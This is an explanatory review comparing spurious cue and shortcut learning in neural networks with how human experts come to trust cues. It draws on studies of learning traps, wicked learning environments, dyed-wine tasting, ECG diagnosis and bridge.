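# Spurious cue learning in human experts and in neural networks

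## What is a spurious cue?

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the right answer in the setting where a learner is trained, but not in the setting where the learner later applies that training. The usual example is the grass in photographs of cows. Most of these photographs show pasture, so an image classifier (a program that learns from labelled pictures to name what a new picture shows) can score well by detecting green. It then fails on a cow on a beach, an example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020).

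People can make the same kind of mistake. Suppose a doctor trains on a ward where nearly every patient with a certain rash has the same disease, then moves to a clinic where the rash usually has a different cause. The old diagnosis will come to mind just as readily, but it will usually be wrong. The doctor could not have discovered the problem from cases on the ward, because the rash predicted the disease well there.

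Psychologists have studied this failure in human experts, and computer scientists have studied it in neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of the connections among many simple units. The two fields use different terms for much the same things, so this report uses one set of terms for both.

A *cue* is any feature of a case that a person or a network can use to judge it. *Cue validity* is how often, or how strongly, a cue predicts the right answer in a given setting. For example, grass may predict cows very well in one collection of photographs and be useless in another. Research on networks tends to call a cue a "feature", and *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) uses "predictivity" for something close to cue validity. It distinguishes predictivity from availability, which is how easily a model can extract the feature from its input.

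The *learning setting* is where a person or network learned to make a judgement, and the *target setting* is where the judgement has to work. For a network, these are the training distribution and the deployment distribution, and cases from a setting that differs systematically from training are "out of distribution". The psychologist Robin Hogarth called learning environments "kind" if they match the target setting and "wicked" if they do not. A *core cue* predicts the answer in both settings, while a *spurious cue* predicts it only in the learning setting. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that uses a spurious cue, such as "green background, therefore cow".

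A spurious cue in the data does no harm if no one uses it. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) also distinguishes between a cue's presence in the data and its use, and it traces spurious cues to two origins. Some come from the world. For example, water correlates with waterbirds because waterbirds spend more time on it than landbirds do. Others come from the way people collected the data, as when one photographer signs all the waterbird pictures and none of the landbird pictures. Fairer sampling would remove the signature's correlation with waterbirds, but not the water's.

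### A formal definition and a case it leaves out

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a compact formal version. Write *y* for the right answer, and split what the learner sees into a core part and a spurious part. Two conditions must hold:

- In training, P(*y* | core, spurious) differs from P(*y* | core).
- In deployment, P(*y* | core, spurious) equals P(*y* | core).

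In training, the spurious cue carries information about the answer that the core cue lacks, so someone who already knows the core cue could guess better by also checking the spurious one. In deployment, the spurious cue adds no information beyond the core cue, so checking it would not improve the guess.

This leaves out a common case. If shape alone identifies every animal in the training pictures, the background adds no information and the first condition fails, yet learners still come to rely on the background. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right, so shape and location each gave the correct answer every time. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the shapes could appear anywhere. Laboratory studies often use designs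 of this kind. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), networks learned from images in which two features, such as shape and colour, each completely determined the label. One feature was always much easier to recover from the trained network than the other, and sometimes the other was harder to recover than it had been before training.

A model can rely on a spurious cue even when the core cue is more reliable in the training data. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a simple linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 features. One feature was always right, in both the training and test data. A second, numerically larger feature was right 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test data. The other 298 features were random noise. The model reached 100% accuracy in training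 but less than 40% on the test, which is worse than random guessing.

The plainer definition, a cue that predicts the answer in the learning setting but not in the target setting, covers both cases, but they need different explanations. When the spurious cue adds information beyond the core cue, a learner that uses it is making good use of the evidence it has. When a perfect core cue makes the spurious cue redundant, the evidence gives no reason to use it, so part of the explanation must be how the learner learns.

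### Why an ordinary test picks the wrong learner

Suppose two learners have to tell cows from camels in photographs, with equal numbers of each. In the learning setting, the background (pasture or desert) indicates the right animal in 95% of the photographs, while body shape indicates it in only 90% because of bad light and odd angles. One learner uses only the background, and the other uses only shape. Both then move to a new setting, where shape is as reliable as before but the background is less reliable.

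| Where the test pictures come from | Background learner | Shape learner |
|---|---|---|
| The learning setting | 95% right | 90% right |
| A new place where the background is right half the time | 50% right | 90% right |
| A new place where the background is right in 5% of cases | 5% right | 90% right |

The background learner scores higher on new pictures from the learning setting, so anyone who chooses between the two learners by that score will choose the wrong one. A larger test of the same kind would only make them more confident in that choice.

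A learner that weighs both cues still ends up relying on the background. If the two cues err independently, they disagree in about 140 of 1,000 pictures from the learning setting. The background is right in 95 of those 140, and shape is right in the other 45. Based on these pictures, the learner's best policy is to side with the background whenever the cues conflict, which means ignoring shape.

The same numbers illustrate the formal conditions. In the learning setting, if shape points to a cow, the chance of a cow is 90%. Pasture behind the animal raises it to 99%, and desert lowers it to 32%. In the new place where the background is right half the time, the chance stays at 90% whatever is behind the animal. Where the background is right only 5% of the time, it is informative again, but pasture now lowers the chance of a cow to 32% and desert raises it to 99%. Strictly speaking, a reversed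 cue therefore fails the second condition, since someone who knew of the reversal could exploit it. But the cue is fully spurious for a learner that doesn't know of the reversal and keeps using the old rule.

The background learner can still be the better choice for some jobs. If the work mixes pictures from old and new places, the background learner is more accurate overall as long as fewer than one picture in nine comes from the place where the background is right half the time. For the place with the reversed background, the limit is one in eighteen. How much a spurious cue matters depends on how often the setting changes, which a test score from the learning setting doesn't measure.

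Tanaka and colleagues found the same reversal of rank in a practical prediction task. Their models had to predict which of two optimisation algorithms, procedures that search for the lowest point of a mathematical function, would do better on a given function. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the values without changing their order does not change the right answer, but it does change 23 of the 59 features that describe the function. On the original test functions, a model with all 59 features had an R² (roughly, the share of variation in the answer that the predictions account for) of 0.85, and a model with only the 36 unaffected features had an R² of 0.45. After the stretching, the full model's R² fell to 0.23, while the restricted model's stayed at 0.45. Under four more random stretchings, the full model's R² was between −0.04 and 0.13. The full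 model relied on the 23 changeable features even though it also had the other 36.

Tanaka and colleagues claim only that this can happen, and they show it for one pair of algorithms on one family of functions. When they also resampled the functions, the comparison between the two models became inconclusive. So the size of the gap is somewhat uncertain, but that hardly weakens the lesson about testing.

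### Noise, missing experience and dislike

Researchers have not settled on one definition. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) list three in use: a feature that works on familiar data but fails when the data change, a feature whose link to the answer is not causal, and a feature that tiny adversarial changes to the input can break. Their own proposal is stricter about core features, which must classify every case correctly, so body shape would not qualify if it were right 90% of the time. It is looser about shortcuts, since their definitions imply that any model that gets some but not all cases right has one. This makes the proposal awkward for comparing networks with human experts, who seldom have a perfect cue.

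Spurious cues differ from noise and from the patterns learned in overfitting. Noise doesn't help a learner tell categories apart, even in training. For example, star pictures and moon pictures both contain white pixels, so the presence of a white pixel doesn't distinguish them. A learner overfits when it relies on accidents of its particular training examples. It then does badly on new examples from the same setting, so an ordinary test detects overfitting, but that test doesn't detect reliance on a spurious cue.

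Missing experience is harder to distinguish from a spurious cue, because it also causes failure in a new setting. A network trained only on photographs may fail on cartoons because they contain features that were not in its training data. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, call this diversity shift, in which some features occur in one setting and never in the other. In correlation shift, the features occur in both settings but their relation to the answer changes. In their example, handwritten digits are red or green, and the link between colour and label flips between training and test. Only correlation shift involves a spurious cue like the grass in the cow example. A doctor who has never seen malaria lacks experience, whereas the doctor from the ward has plenty of experience but is misled by it. The distinction matters in practice because most of the training methods that Ye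 and colleagues compared beat ordinary training on at most one of the two kinds of shift.

People also call some cues spurious merely because they dislike them. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one that arises by chance or through a third variable. Bell and Wang (2026) read 287 machine-learning papers for *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* and found only 12 that used the word "spurious" in a causal sense. In most papers, the researchers judged a correlation by one or more of four other standards.

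| Sense of "spurious" | The complaint about the cue | Papers (of 287) |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | It does not hold in new data | 126 |
| Relevance | It has no bearing on the task | 104 |
| Harmfulness | Using it does social or ethical harm | 80 |
| Human-likeness | A person would not use it | 53 |

Generalisability is the sense of "spurious" that matters for learning and target settings. Bell and Wang object that researchers who appeal to it rarely say which new data they mean, and that no correlation holds in every conceivable setting. They are right, and the remedy is to name the target setting whenever a cue is called spurious.

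Some cues are spurious in the causal sense but still usable in the target setting. In Bell and Wang's example, the height of the tide and the brightness of the night are linked because the moon drives both. Neither causes the other, but the link is stable, so brightness would predict the tide quite well.

Whether a cue is relevant depends on the intended task. The background is irrelevant for a program that should recognise birds by their bodies, but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that it is relevant for one that should sort them by habitat. Human-likeness is a doubtful standard when people want a machine to outperform them. For example, a medical program that detects a real sign of disease that doctors overlook has not learned a spurious cue.

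Harm is the sense of "spurious" most likely to cause confusion. Much online abuse is aimed at minority groups, so a mention of such a group predicts abuse, and Bell and Wang treat this as a true and stable fact. A filter that relies on this cue will also flag people who are only describing themselves. That is a good reason to reject the filter, but the cue is still valid across all posts. If the target setting contains only harmless mentions of those groups, the cue misleads every time and counts as spurious.

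### The comparison between animals, people and networks

In *Lessons for artificial intelligence from the study of natural stupidity*, Rich and Gureckis (2019) start from research on human bias and name three broad causes: small and incomplete datasets, learning from the results of one's own decisions, and biased ways of drawing and checking conclusions. They pair psychological findings on each cause with work on machine learning, and conclude that machines share many human limitations "for many of the same reasons".

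Geirhos and colleagues approach shortcut learning from comparative psychology, the study of mental abilities across species, which calls the problem unintended cue learning. In their best-known example, rats learned to find their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. The rats had seemed to be using small differences in the walls' colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. Once the experimenters controlled for odour, the ability disappeared. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a student who learns a chapter by rote and does well on a multiple-choice exam but could not use the material for anything else. They suggest that shortcut learning may be common to biological and artificial learners.

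The rat story illustrates the idea well but is weak evidence. Its source is a personal communication from the psychologist Nicholas Rawlins in the early 1990s, which Rawlins confirmed by email in 2019. The rats also resemble the network and the student more in outcome than in cause. The rats could barely see the colours, so they could hardly have used the cue that the experimenters intended. The network that sorted stars from moons was given the shapes in every picture but learned their locations instead. The student could have read for understanding, but the exam rewarded something else.

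## How do experts come to trust cues that hold only where they trained?

Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust the intuition of experts. Gary Klein studied fire crew commanders and found that they usually thought of only one plan, which was all they needed. Daniel Kahneman started from his own failure to predict which candidates would do well in officer training, when he assessed them for the Israeli army. He felt sure of his assessments, even after figures from the training school showed that they predicted almost nothing. After comparing their views for several years, Kahneman and Klein (2009) reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that they agreed about most of what they had expected to dispute.

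Both accept Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation brings back information from memory, and that information supplies the answer. A nurse who senses that a newborn is gravely ill is doing much the same thing as someone who notices that a friend looks tired. Nurses in one intensive care unit could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, although at first they could not explain how. Researchers who went through particular cases with them found a range of cues, some of them new to the medical literature.

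If intuition is recognition, it is reliable only when the setting contains valid cues and the person has had a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Long-range political forecasting lacks valid cues. Experienced experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible. In other cases, people lack the practice. A fire in a skyscraper whose supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding may well give warning signs, but firefighters have had no chance to learn them.

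Kahneman accepted that much professional intuition is real skill, and that experts are not inept just because simple formulas often outperform them. In a review of 136 comparisons, mostly from psychology and medicine, formulas predicted better in 63, clinicians did in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. But most of these tasks had weak or noisy cues, and the studies did not show clinicians missing a highly valid cue that the formula used. Klein accepted that formulas do better when cues are weak or noisy, and that experienced professionals can have compelling intuitions about matters in which they have no skill. They described their remaining differences as more emotional than intellectual, such as Kahneman's enjoyment of seeing overconfident experts exposed and Klein's of hearing about bureaucratic procedures that failed.

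They also agreed that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. An answer comes to mind without any indication of its source, so a lucky guess or a crude rule of thumb can feel the same as skill. Confidence depends largely on how consistent the available information is, whatever its quality, and several weak cues that repeat the same information can make a person very sure. Klein's experts seemed less prone to this. Weather forecasters and engineers tend to refuse questions outside their competence, perhaps because they get clear feedback and face the consequences of their mistakes directly. Skilled people can also notice that a case is odd because it breaks a familiar pattern, but this helps little with a spurious cue. The rash that the doctor in the earlier example learned on the ward looks the same in the clinic, so it breaks no pattern, and the doctor stays as confident as on the ward,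 where that confidence was justified.

### Cues that are valid in one setting only

The two conditions might not have warned that doctor. Kahneman and Klein call an environment highly valid if it has "stable relationships" between identifiable cues and later events, but they do not say how widely a relationship has to hold to count as stable. The rash easily meets the conditions on the ward, where it is common, it predicts the disease, and the diagnosis soon proves right, but it fails when the ward and the clinic are considered together.

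Their practical advice supports the stricter reading. They recommend judging an intuition by the validity of the environment where the person makes the judgement and by the person's history of learning the rules of that environment. The ward doctor has no such history in the clinic, so the intuition fails there. The conditions therefore exclude a spurious cue, but only for someone who already knows that the ward and the clinic are different environments. The paper's own examples define environments much more broadly, since it rates medicine as a whole as fairly high in validity.

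The boundaries may have to be narrow. A few of the nurses' cues for infection in newborns were the opposite of the signs in adults. A nurse with twenty years on adult wards would have learned valid cues with plenty of feedback, and might misread a newborn because of that experience.

Kahneman and Klein come closest to the problem when they discuss "fractionated expertise", which is skill in some parts of a job but not in others. An auditor, for example, may be good at checking unpaid invoices but poor at spotting fraud. Klein had in mind experts who do their usual task in an unfamiliar situation and know it is unfamiliar. Kahneman thought more of professionals who put their knowledge to a new use and don't realise that it no longer applies. Like Klein's experts, the ward doctor does the usual task in a new situation, but like Kahneman's professionals, doesn't realise that anything has changed.

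One of the paper's conditions for replacing experts with a formula is that changes over time should be unlikely to make the formula obsolete, and that people should keep watching for such changes. The paper sets no equally explicit condition for experts. There seems to be no good reason for this difference, since a doctor's rule can also go out of date.

### The typhoid doctor and the two settings

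Robin Hogarth introduced the idea of wicked learning environments in 2001 with a story from the medical writer Lewis Thomas. In the early twentieth century, a physician at a New York hospital was famous for recognising typhoid before anyone else could. He believed he could detect the disease from the tongue, so he felt patients' tongues before making his forecasts. Because he did not wash his hands, he infected the patients, and his forecasts kept coming true.

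Each new case of typhoid strengthened the doctor's belief and gave him a reason to examine more tongues. But the story covers only the patients he predicted would get the disease. If he also felt the tongues of patients he then declared safe, some of them should have fallen ill too, and counting those cases might have shown that something was wrong. Thomas published the story in 1983, long after the events, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

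Hogarth's definition of "wicked" has changed. *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (Hogarth, 2002) defines "kind" and "wicked" by feedback, which is accurate and timely in a kind environment and missing or misleading in a wicked one. The definition given above, based on whether the settings match, comes from *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015). The ward doctor got prompt and accurate feedback, so the ward was kind by the older definition but wicked by the newer one, at least for someone who would go on to work in the clinic.

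The 2015 paper distinguishes six ways the two settings can match or fail to match. In its running example, a personnel manager has learned from past applicants how test scores relate to job performance, and now uses the scores to choose among new applicants.

| Case | How the settings compare | What happens in the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| A (kind) | They match exactly | Scores predict performance perfectly |
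| B (kind) | They match apart from random error | Scores predict performance imperfectly |
| C (wicked) | The learning setting lacks part of the target setting | The manager never sees how low scorers perform, because the firm doesn't hire them |
| D (wicked) | The target setting lacks part of the learning setting | High scorers have stopped applying, and the manager doesn't know |
| E (wicked) | They overlap only in part | The firm gives its recruits special help, which raises their performance |
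| F (wicked) | They have nothing in common | The manager judges by physical appearance, which is unrelated to performance |

Predictions in a kind setting can still be inaccurate. With enough noise, they can be worse in case B than in case C, though the errors in B are random. Because the errors in C are systematic, more experience of the same sort may not reduce them. A changing setting can also be kind. For example, someone who has lived through several winters can learn the cycle of the seasons and predict the next one.

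The scheme sorts settings by the information they contain, not by whether a cue has changed its meaning. In Case D, for example, the high scorers have disappeared because the local university lowered its admission standards. A manager who relies only on the scores might lose little, since a given score may still mean what it used to. But a manager who had come to treat a degree from that university as a sign of quality would now be using a spurious cue.

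Case C suggests one way the ward doctor's cue could have arisen. Suppose family doctors sent patients to the ward only if they already suspected the disease. Patients whose rash had some other cause would then have gone elsewhere. The rash would have looked like a much better sign of the disease than it is among patients in general, even though the doctor's observations were all correct.

People usually assume that the setting where they learned matches the one where they apply what they learned. Hogarth and colleagues think this is understandable because many judgements need only be roughly right, the assumption takes little thought, and even a person who knows that some cases are missing may not know how to correct for them. Hogarth and colleagues would rather change the setting, for instance by letting people watch simulated outcomes, than rely on people to correct for missing cases.

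### How experience can confirm a wrong cue

An expert who sees outcomes only for the cases they selected can't tell a good cue from a worthless one. As Hogarth sums up his 1978 paper with Hillel Einhorn, taking one action can prevent a person from learning what the alternatives would have led to. Some feedback then only makes the person more confident in a mistaken belief.

Suppose 100 people apply for a job, 70 of them could do it well, and the firm's test does not predict which ones. The manager hires the 20 with the highest scores, and 14 of them do well. Of the 80 rejected applicants, 56 would also have done well, so the success rate would be 70% in both groups. The manager sees only the people hired, and their 70% success rate looks like support for the test. That rate is accurate, but the manager can't tell whether the test works without knowing how the rejected applicants would have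 done.

A related problem arises when the expert's own action helps cause the predicted outcome. Suppose the firm also gives its recruits excellent mentors, who turn four of the six weak ones into good workers, so that 18 of the 20 succeed. In the first version of the example, a manager could have exposed the worthless test by checking how the rejected applicants did in similar jobs elsewhere. Here the same check would show 90% success among high scorers and 70% among the rest, so the test would seem to work. To find the error, the firm would have to hire some low scorers and give them the same mentors.

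The typhoid doctor is the extreme case because he caused the disease he predicted. A network trained on patients' outcomes can go wrong in a similar way if treatment has altered those outcomes. In Hogarth's everyday example, you smile at an acquaintance, who smiles back, and you conclude that this person likes you. If you hadn't smiled, the acquaintance might not have smiled either, and you would have concluded something else.

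Avoidance can also keep a wrong belief from being corrected. Psychologists call this the "hot stove" effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, Rich and Gureckis (2015) give the example of a weekly lecture series that is usually good. A newcomer happens to attend a boring lecture, decides that the whole series is boring, and stays away, so never hears the lectures that would correct this belief. But a newcomer who hears the one brilliant talk in a dull series will come back and soon learn the truth. Experience therefore tends to correct beliefs that are too favourable but not those that are too harsh.

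### Learning traps

The newcomer in the lecture example had the bad luck to come on the wrong day. Alexander Rich and Todd Gureckis realised that people could get stuck in the same way even when outcomes involve no luck, if the outcome depends on more than one feature. In *The limits of learning* (2018), they call the result a learning trap, a false belief that stays stable despite extensive experience.

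In their experiments, the players are beekeepers who visit hives of cartoon bees. A bee is dangerous only if it has two particular features together, such as two legs and single wings. Suppose one of these bees stings a player, who blames the legs and then avoids every bee with two legs. Two-legged bees with double wings are friendly, but the player never visits one to find out. Every bee the player does visit has six legs and gives honey, so the player never gets stung again and each visit seems to confirm the mistaken rule.

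Rich and Gureckis (2015) tested this on 101 people recruited online. Players chose whether to take honey from bees of 16 kinds, which differed in legs, body pattern, wings and antennae. Two of these four features determined whether a bee was dangerous, and 4 of the 16 kinds were. Players met each kind four times. Taking honey from a friendly bee earned them 2 cents, trying to take it from a dangerous one cost them 10 cents, and avoiding a bee earned nothing. One group had partial feedback and learned whether a bee was dangerous only if they tried to take its honey. The other group had full feedback and also learned whether the bees they avoided were dangerous.

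In a final test without feedback, the full-feedback group chose correctly 81.5% of the time and the partial-feedback group 71.5%. The partial-feedback group could have scored lower out of general confusion rather than reliance on one feature, so Rich and Gureckis also measured how often each player's choices matched the closest one-feature rule. A player who used both features perfectly would match that rule on 75% of the bees, and a player who used only one would match it on all of them. The averages were 74% with full feedback and 83% with partial feedback, which suggests that many people in the partial-feedback group relied on a single feature.

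The trap did not cost players much money. A player who used both features perfectly would earn 24 cents per 16 bees, while one who used a single relevant feature would earn 16 cents. The two groups' average earnings did not differ significantly, partly because a few people with full feedback approached nearly every bee and took the losses. When asked which features had mattered, 40.4% of the full-feedback group and 22.9% of the partial-feedback group picked the right pair, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

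Simulations in the same paper help show what causes the trap. A computer model of category learning fell into it when it had partial feedback and could shift its attention towards features that seemed useful. Without these shifts, the model learned more slowly but ended up near the best possible score. It also escaped the trap when it received the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen bees. So the trap arose in the model only when feedback was missing for the specific bees it avoided, rather than for a random set.

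Rich and Gureckis (2018) extended the work to a series of experiments. The tasks included judging job applicants as well as bees, according to a summary in *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2023). A large proportion of people with partial feedback fell into the trap, while most people with full feedback learned the correct rule. Rich and Gureckis also tried to prevent the trap by making individual cases more distinctive, making outcomes partly random or hiding some features. None of these changes helped, although their earlier simulations had suggested that distinctive cases or hidden features would work, given enough practice.

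A first bad experience can make the trap more likely. In *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) gave 456 people a similar task with three features and 96 practice rounds, and varied the order of the first 24 bees. In the misleading order, one feature predicted danger perfectly for the first 18 bees, but the next six all had that feature and were friendly. In the protective order, people met every kind of friendly bee before the first dangerous one. The table shows the share of people whose choices in the final test fitted each rule.

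| Feedback and order of the first bees | Used one feature | Used both features |
|---|---|---|
| Partial, random order | 21.3% | 48% |
| Partial, misleading order | 42.7% | 40% |
| Partial, protective order | 28.9% | 54% |
| Full, random order | 5.3% | 72% |
| Full, misleading order | 8% | 72% |
| Full, protective order | 3.7% | 83.8% |

The misleading order reproduces the ward doctor's problem in a few minutes. One cue is always right for the first 18 bees, the learning setting, but often misleads for the rest, the target setting. Nearly everyone recovered from the bad start when given full feedback, but with partial feedback more than four in ten were still using a single feature at the end. The protective order left the share of one-feature users no lower than a random order did, so a good start seems to have offered little protection.

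These results partly support Kahneman and Klein, who wrote that people will find simple, valid cues if they get enough experience and rapid feedback, except in wicked environments. In the bee task, the right rule was simple and always valid. Most people found it with full feedback, and about half did with partial feedback. Even the partial feedback was always true, so an environment can be wicked without false feedback, because feedback can mislead by what it leaves out.

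Lee and colleagues studied what trapped people do when the rule changes. After 64 rounds, they switched the dangerous combination without telling the players, for example from two legs with single wings to two legs with double wings. Of the 21 people with partial feedback who had been avoiding all two-legged bees, or the equivalent for other features, 19 were still using the same rule at the end, and none had noticed a change. In a second experiment, the instructions warned players that the bees' behaviour might change once. The warning helped people who had already learned the correct rule, but 93% of those in this trap kept to their old rule.

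However, failing to notice the change did not make these players' results worse. All the dangerous bees still had two legs, so avoiding two-legged bees kept the players as safe as before, and they missed the same number of friendly ones. Players who had been avoiding single-winged bees did worse, because after the change all of those bees were friendly and the dangerous ones were among the double-winged bees they used to trust. They started to get stung, and 67% of them noticed the change. Most gave up the old rule, but most did not learn the new one. Losses give people some warning that a cue has reversed, but if the cue only makes them miss opportunities, they can keep using it without noticing.

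All of these experiments used volunteers who practised briefly for small sums, so they don't show how often experts fall into learning traps. Rich and Gureckis suggest that firms could fall into the same trap when screening job applicants, rejecting many good candidates because of one feature on the application form. The situations are similar in that employers don't usually learn how the people they turned down would have done. But people in a firm can also learn from colleagues, competitors and records, which the beekeepers in these studies could not.

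The economist Pedro Bordalo doubts that missing feedback is the whole explanation. In conference slides titled *Discussion of “Limits of Learning”*, Bordalo (2025) points to an experiment in which people had to judge from a test result whether someone had a rare disease. They knew how rare the disease was and how accurate the test was, and they saw the true answer after every round, yet they kept neglecting the disease's rarity for up to 200 rounds. People who received no statistics formed more accurate beliefs, perhaps because they paid more attention to the outcomes. Bordalo proposes that people first decide what kind of problem they face, and that this decision determines which features they attend to.

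Even with full feedback, most people in the 2015 bee study could not name the two features that mattered. In the bee study by Liu and colleagues, more than a quarter of those with full feedback and a random order did not end up using the correct rule. But only 5.3% of that group were using a single feature, compared with 21.3% under partial feedback. Missing feedback therefore explains much of the reliance on a single feature, though not every failure to learn the rule.

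### Cues that never came from the data

Some experts trust cues that predicted nothing even where they trained. In the late 1960s the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman studied the signs that clinicians read into patients' drawings and inkblot answers. Many clinicians said, for example, that suspicious patients tend to draw unusual eyes. The Chapmans showed untrained students a set of drawings, each labelled with symptoms, in which the eyes and the suspiciousness were unrelated. The students reported the same link as the clinicians. People already associate eyes with suspicion, and this was apparently enough to make them see a link in the drawings.

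The Chapmans called this an illusory correlation. Hogarth and colleagues point out that researchers use the term for two things. A person may see a correlation that exists in the cases they met because some process filtered out the others, as on the doctor's ward. Or they may see a correlation that isn't in those cases because they expected it, as the Chapmans' students did. Only the first kind can produce a spurious cue that predicts the answer in the learning setting.

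It can be hard to tell whether an expert learned a misleading cue from past cases or already believed in it. Kahneman and Klein mention baseball scouts who had ample opportunity to learn which players would succeed but gave too much weight to a player's appearance. The scouts may have started with an idea of what an athlete looks like. Or clubs may have given good-looking players more chances, so that looks really did predict success in the careers the scouts followed. Counting the scouts' own past cases would help to separate these explanations. If appearance did not predict success even among the players they followed, the first explanation would be more likely. If it did, the count would support the scouts, and only the careers of players whom the clubs had passed over or neglected could show that they were wrong.

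## How do experts do when their usual cues stop holding?

Records of past cases can show whether a cue predicted the right answer, but not whether an expert relied on it. An experimenter can test this by changing the cue or the setting and seeing whether the expert's judgements get worse. If they do, the expert may be following a cue that now points to the wrong answer, or may never have learned to judge the new kind of case.

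The pattern of errors helps to distinguish these explanations. People who lack experience have to guess, so their errors should follow no consistent pattern. People who follow a spurious cue should keep giving the answer it suggests, and should do worse than chance if the cue has reversed. To improve, the first group needs more cases of the kind they have rarely seen, while the second needs cases in which the cue visibly fails.

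### White wine dyed red

Wine tasters have good reason to look at a wine's colour, which almost always shows whether it is a red or a white. Smell is much less reliable. In *The Color of Odors*, Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu (2001) estimate from their own tests that people who can only smell a wine name its colour correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

Researchers tested how a misleading colour affects the way winemaking students describe wine. Fifty-four students at the University of Bordeaux compared a white wine with a red one, listed the smells they noticed, and marked which wine had more of each. A week later, they used their own lists to compare two glasses of the same white wine, one of which the researchers had dyed red with grape pigment. The students mostly described the dyed wine with the terms they had used for the real red, such as blackcurrant and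 cherry, rather than their white-wine terms.

The dye may not have been completely neutral. In a check, 50 other people tried to pick the odd glass out of three without seeing the colour, and they succeeded in 120 of 300 trials. Morrot and colleagues concluded that there was no real difference, but guessing would give about 100 successes on average, and 120 or more in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments. Still, a difference this faint is very unlikely to have made a white wine smell of cherries.

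The forced choice is a bigger weakness. For each term, the students had to pick one of two glasses of the same wine, so even a slight influence of colour could have tipped nearly every choice. *How to transform the odor of a white wine into a red* (Twistel, Von Castell and Oberfeld-Twistel, 2022) used ratings instead, and tasters still found red-wine smells stronger in the dyed wine than in the undyed one. When black glasses hid the colour, tasters also noticed some of these smells in the white wine, though less strongly than in a real red. Twistel and colleagues suggest that the red colour draws attention to smells the white wine really has.

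Neither experiment shows whether expertise makes people more dependent on colour. *The Nose Knows* (Parr, White and Heatherbell, 2003) compared 29 New Zealand wine experts, including winemakers, judges and critics, with 23 people who drank wine socially. Each person chose two terms for a Chardonnay and two for a Pinot Noir, then rated several wines on all four terms from 0 to 100. One was the Chardonnay dyed red, and every wine came in both clear and black glasses.

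The experts described the dyed Chardonnay more accurately when they couldn't see its colour. But even in clear glasses they rated it higher on their white-wine terms than on their red-wine terms, so the colour biased them without overriding what they smelled. The social drinkers gave the dyed wine similar ratings on both kinds of term. Parr and colleagues conclude that the red colour influenced them too, but that they lacked the knowledge to deal with the conflict between colour and smell. This is doubtful, because the social drinkers did no better when black glasses hid the colour. They may simply have found it hard to match smells to words.

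Other work also suggests that experience increases colour's influence on tasters. Parr and colleagues cite a 1963 experiment in which added colour changed experienced tasters' judgements of sweetness more than those of inexperienced drinkers. International Wine Challenge's *Fake rosé news* summarises a 2019 study in which experienced tasters judged a white wine dyed pink to be more like a rosé than like the original white.

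The tasters knew both red and white wines well, so these experiments show reliance on a cue rather than a lack of experience. But colour is hardly a spurious cue in their normal work, because they don't need to judge dyed wine. It would be spurious in, for example, a competition where the judges took a deep gold colour as a sign of age and many of the wines were young but unusually deep in colour. Parr and colleagues tried to imitate an aged white by dyeing the Chardonnay gold, and found no effect on the experts. They point out that some of the experts' terms, such as "buttery", should fit an older wine better and others, such as "fresh", worse, so real effects could have cancelled out.

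### A patient who resembles an earlier one

Doctors can pick up a misleading cue from very few cases. In *Influence of a single example on subsequent electrocardiogram interpretation*, Hatala (1999) gave 41 medical students and 27 family medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) a teaching session on electrocardiograms, traces of the heart's electrical activity. Each trace came with a short description of the patient. In the test that followed, some new traces came with descriptions resembling those of earlier patients, but the correct diagnosis was different.

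The residents diagnosed 46% of the traces correctly when they had not met a similar patient in the session, and 23% when they had. The students did equally well in both conditions.

A lack of experience can't explain the residents' drop, because the conditions differed only in whether an earlier example resembled the patient. The description worked as a spurious cue because it went with one diagnosis during teaching and another in the test. What doctors know about a patient is often a valid cue, but the residents erred by letting a resemblance to an earlier patient outweigh the trace.

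Kahneman and Klein's account of intuition as recognition suggests why the students' accuracy did not fall. If residents diagnose partly by recalling similar patients, a misleading resemblance can bring the wrong diagnosis to mind. Students may rely more on textbook rules. Or they may have read the traces so poorly that their accuracy could hardly fall.

### Bridge with new rules

In these experiments, nobody told the participants that a cue had stopped working. Bridge players who get new rules will almost certainly notice the change, but their old habits may still interfere. Frensch and Sternberg (1989) had experts and novices play bridge against a computer under altered rules. Some changes were superficial, such as new names for the suits. A deeper change had the player of the lowest card start the next round, instead of the player of the winning card.

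Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) report in *Inflexibility of experts* that experts had more trouble than novices adapting to deep changes in a card game, while superficial changes hurt the novices more. A likely reason is that experts plan several rounds ahead, and their plans depend on who will lead. A novice who thinks about one card at a time has fewer plans to revise. The experts still played the altered game better than the novices did.

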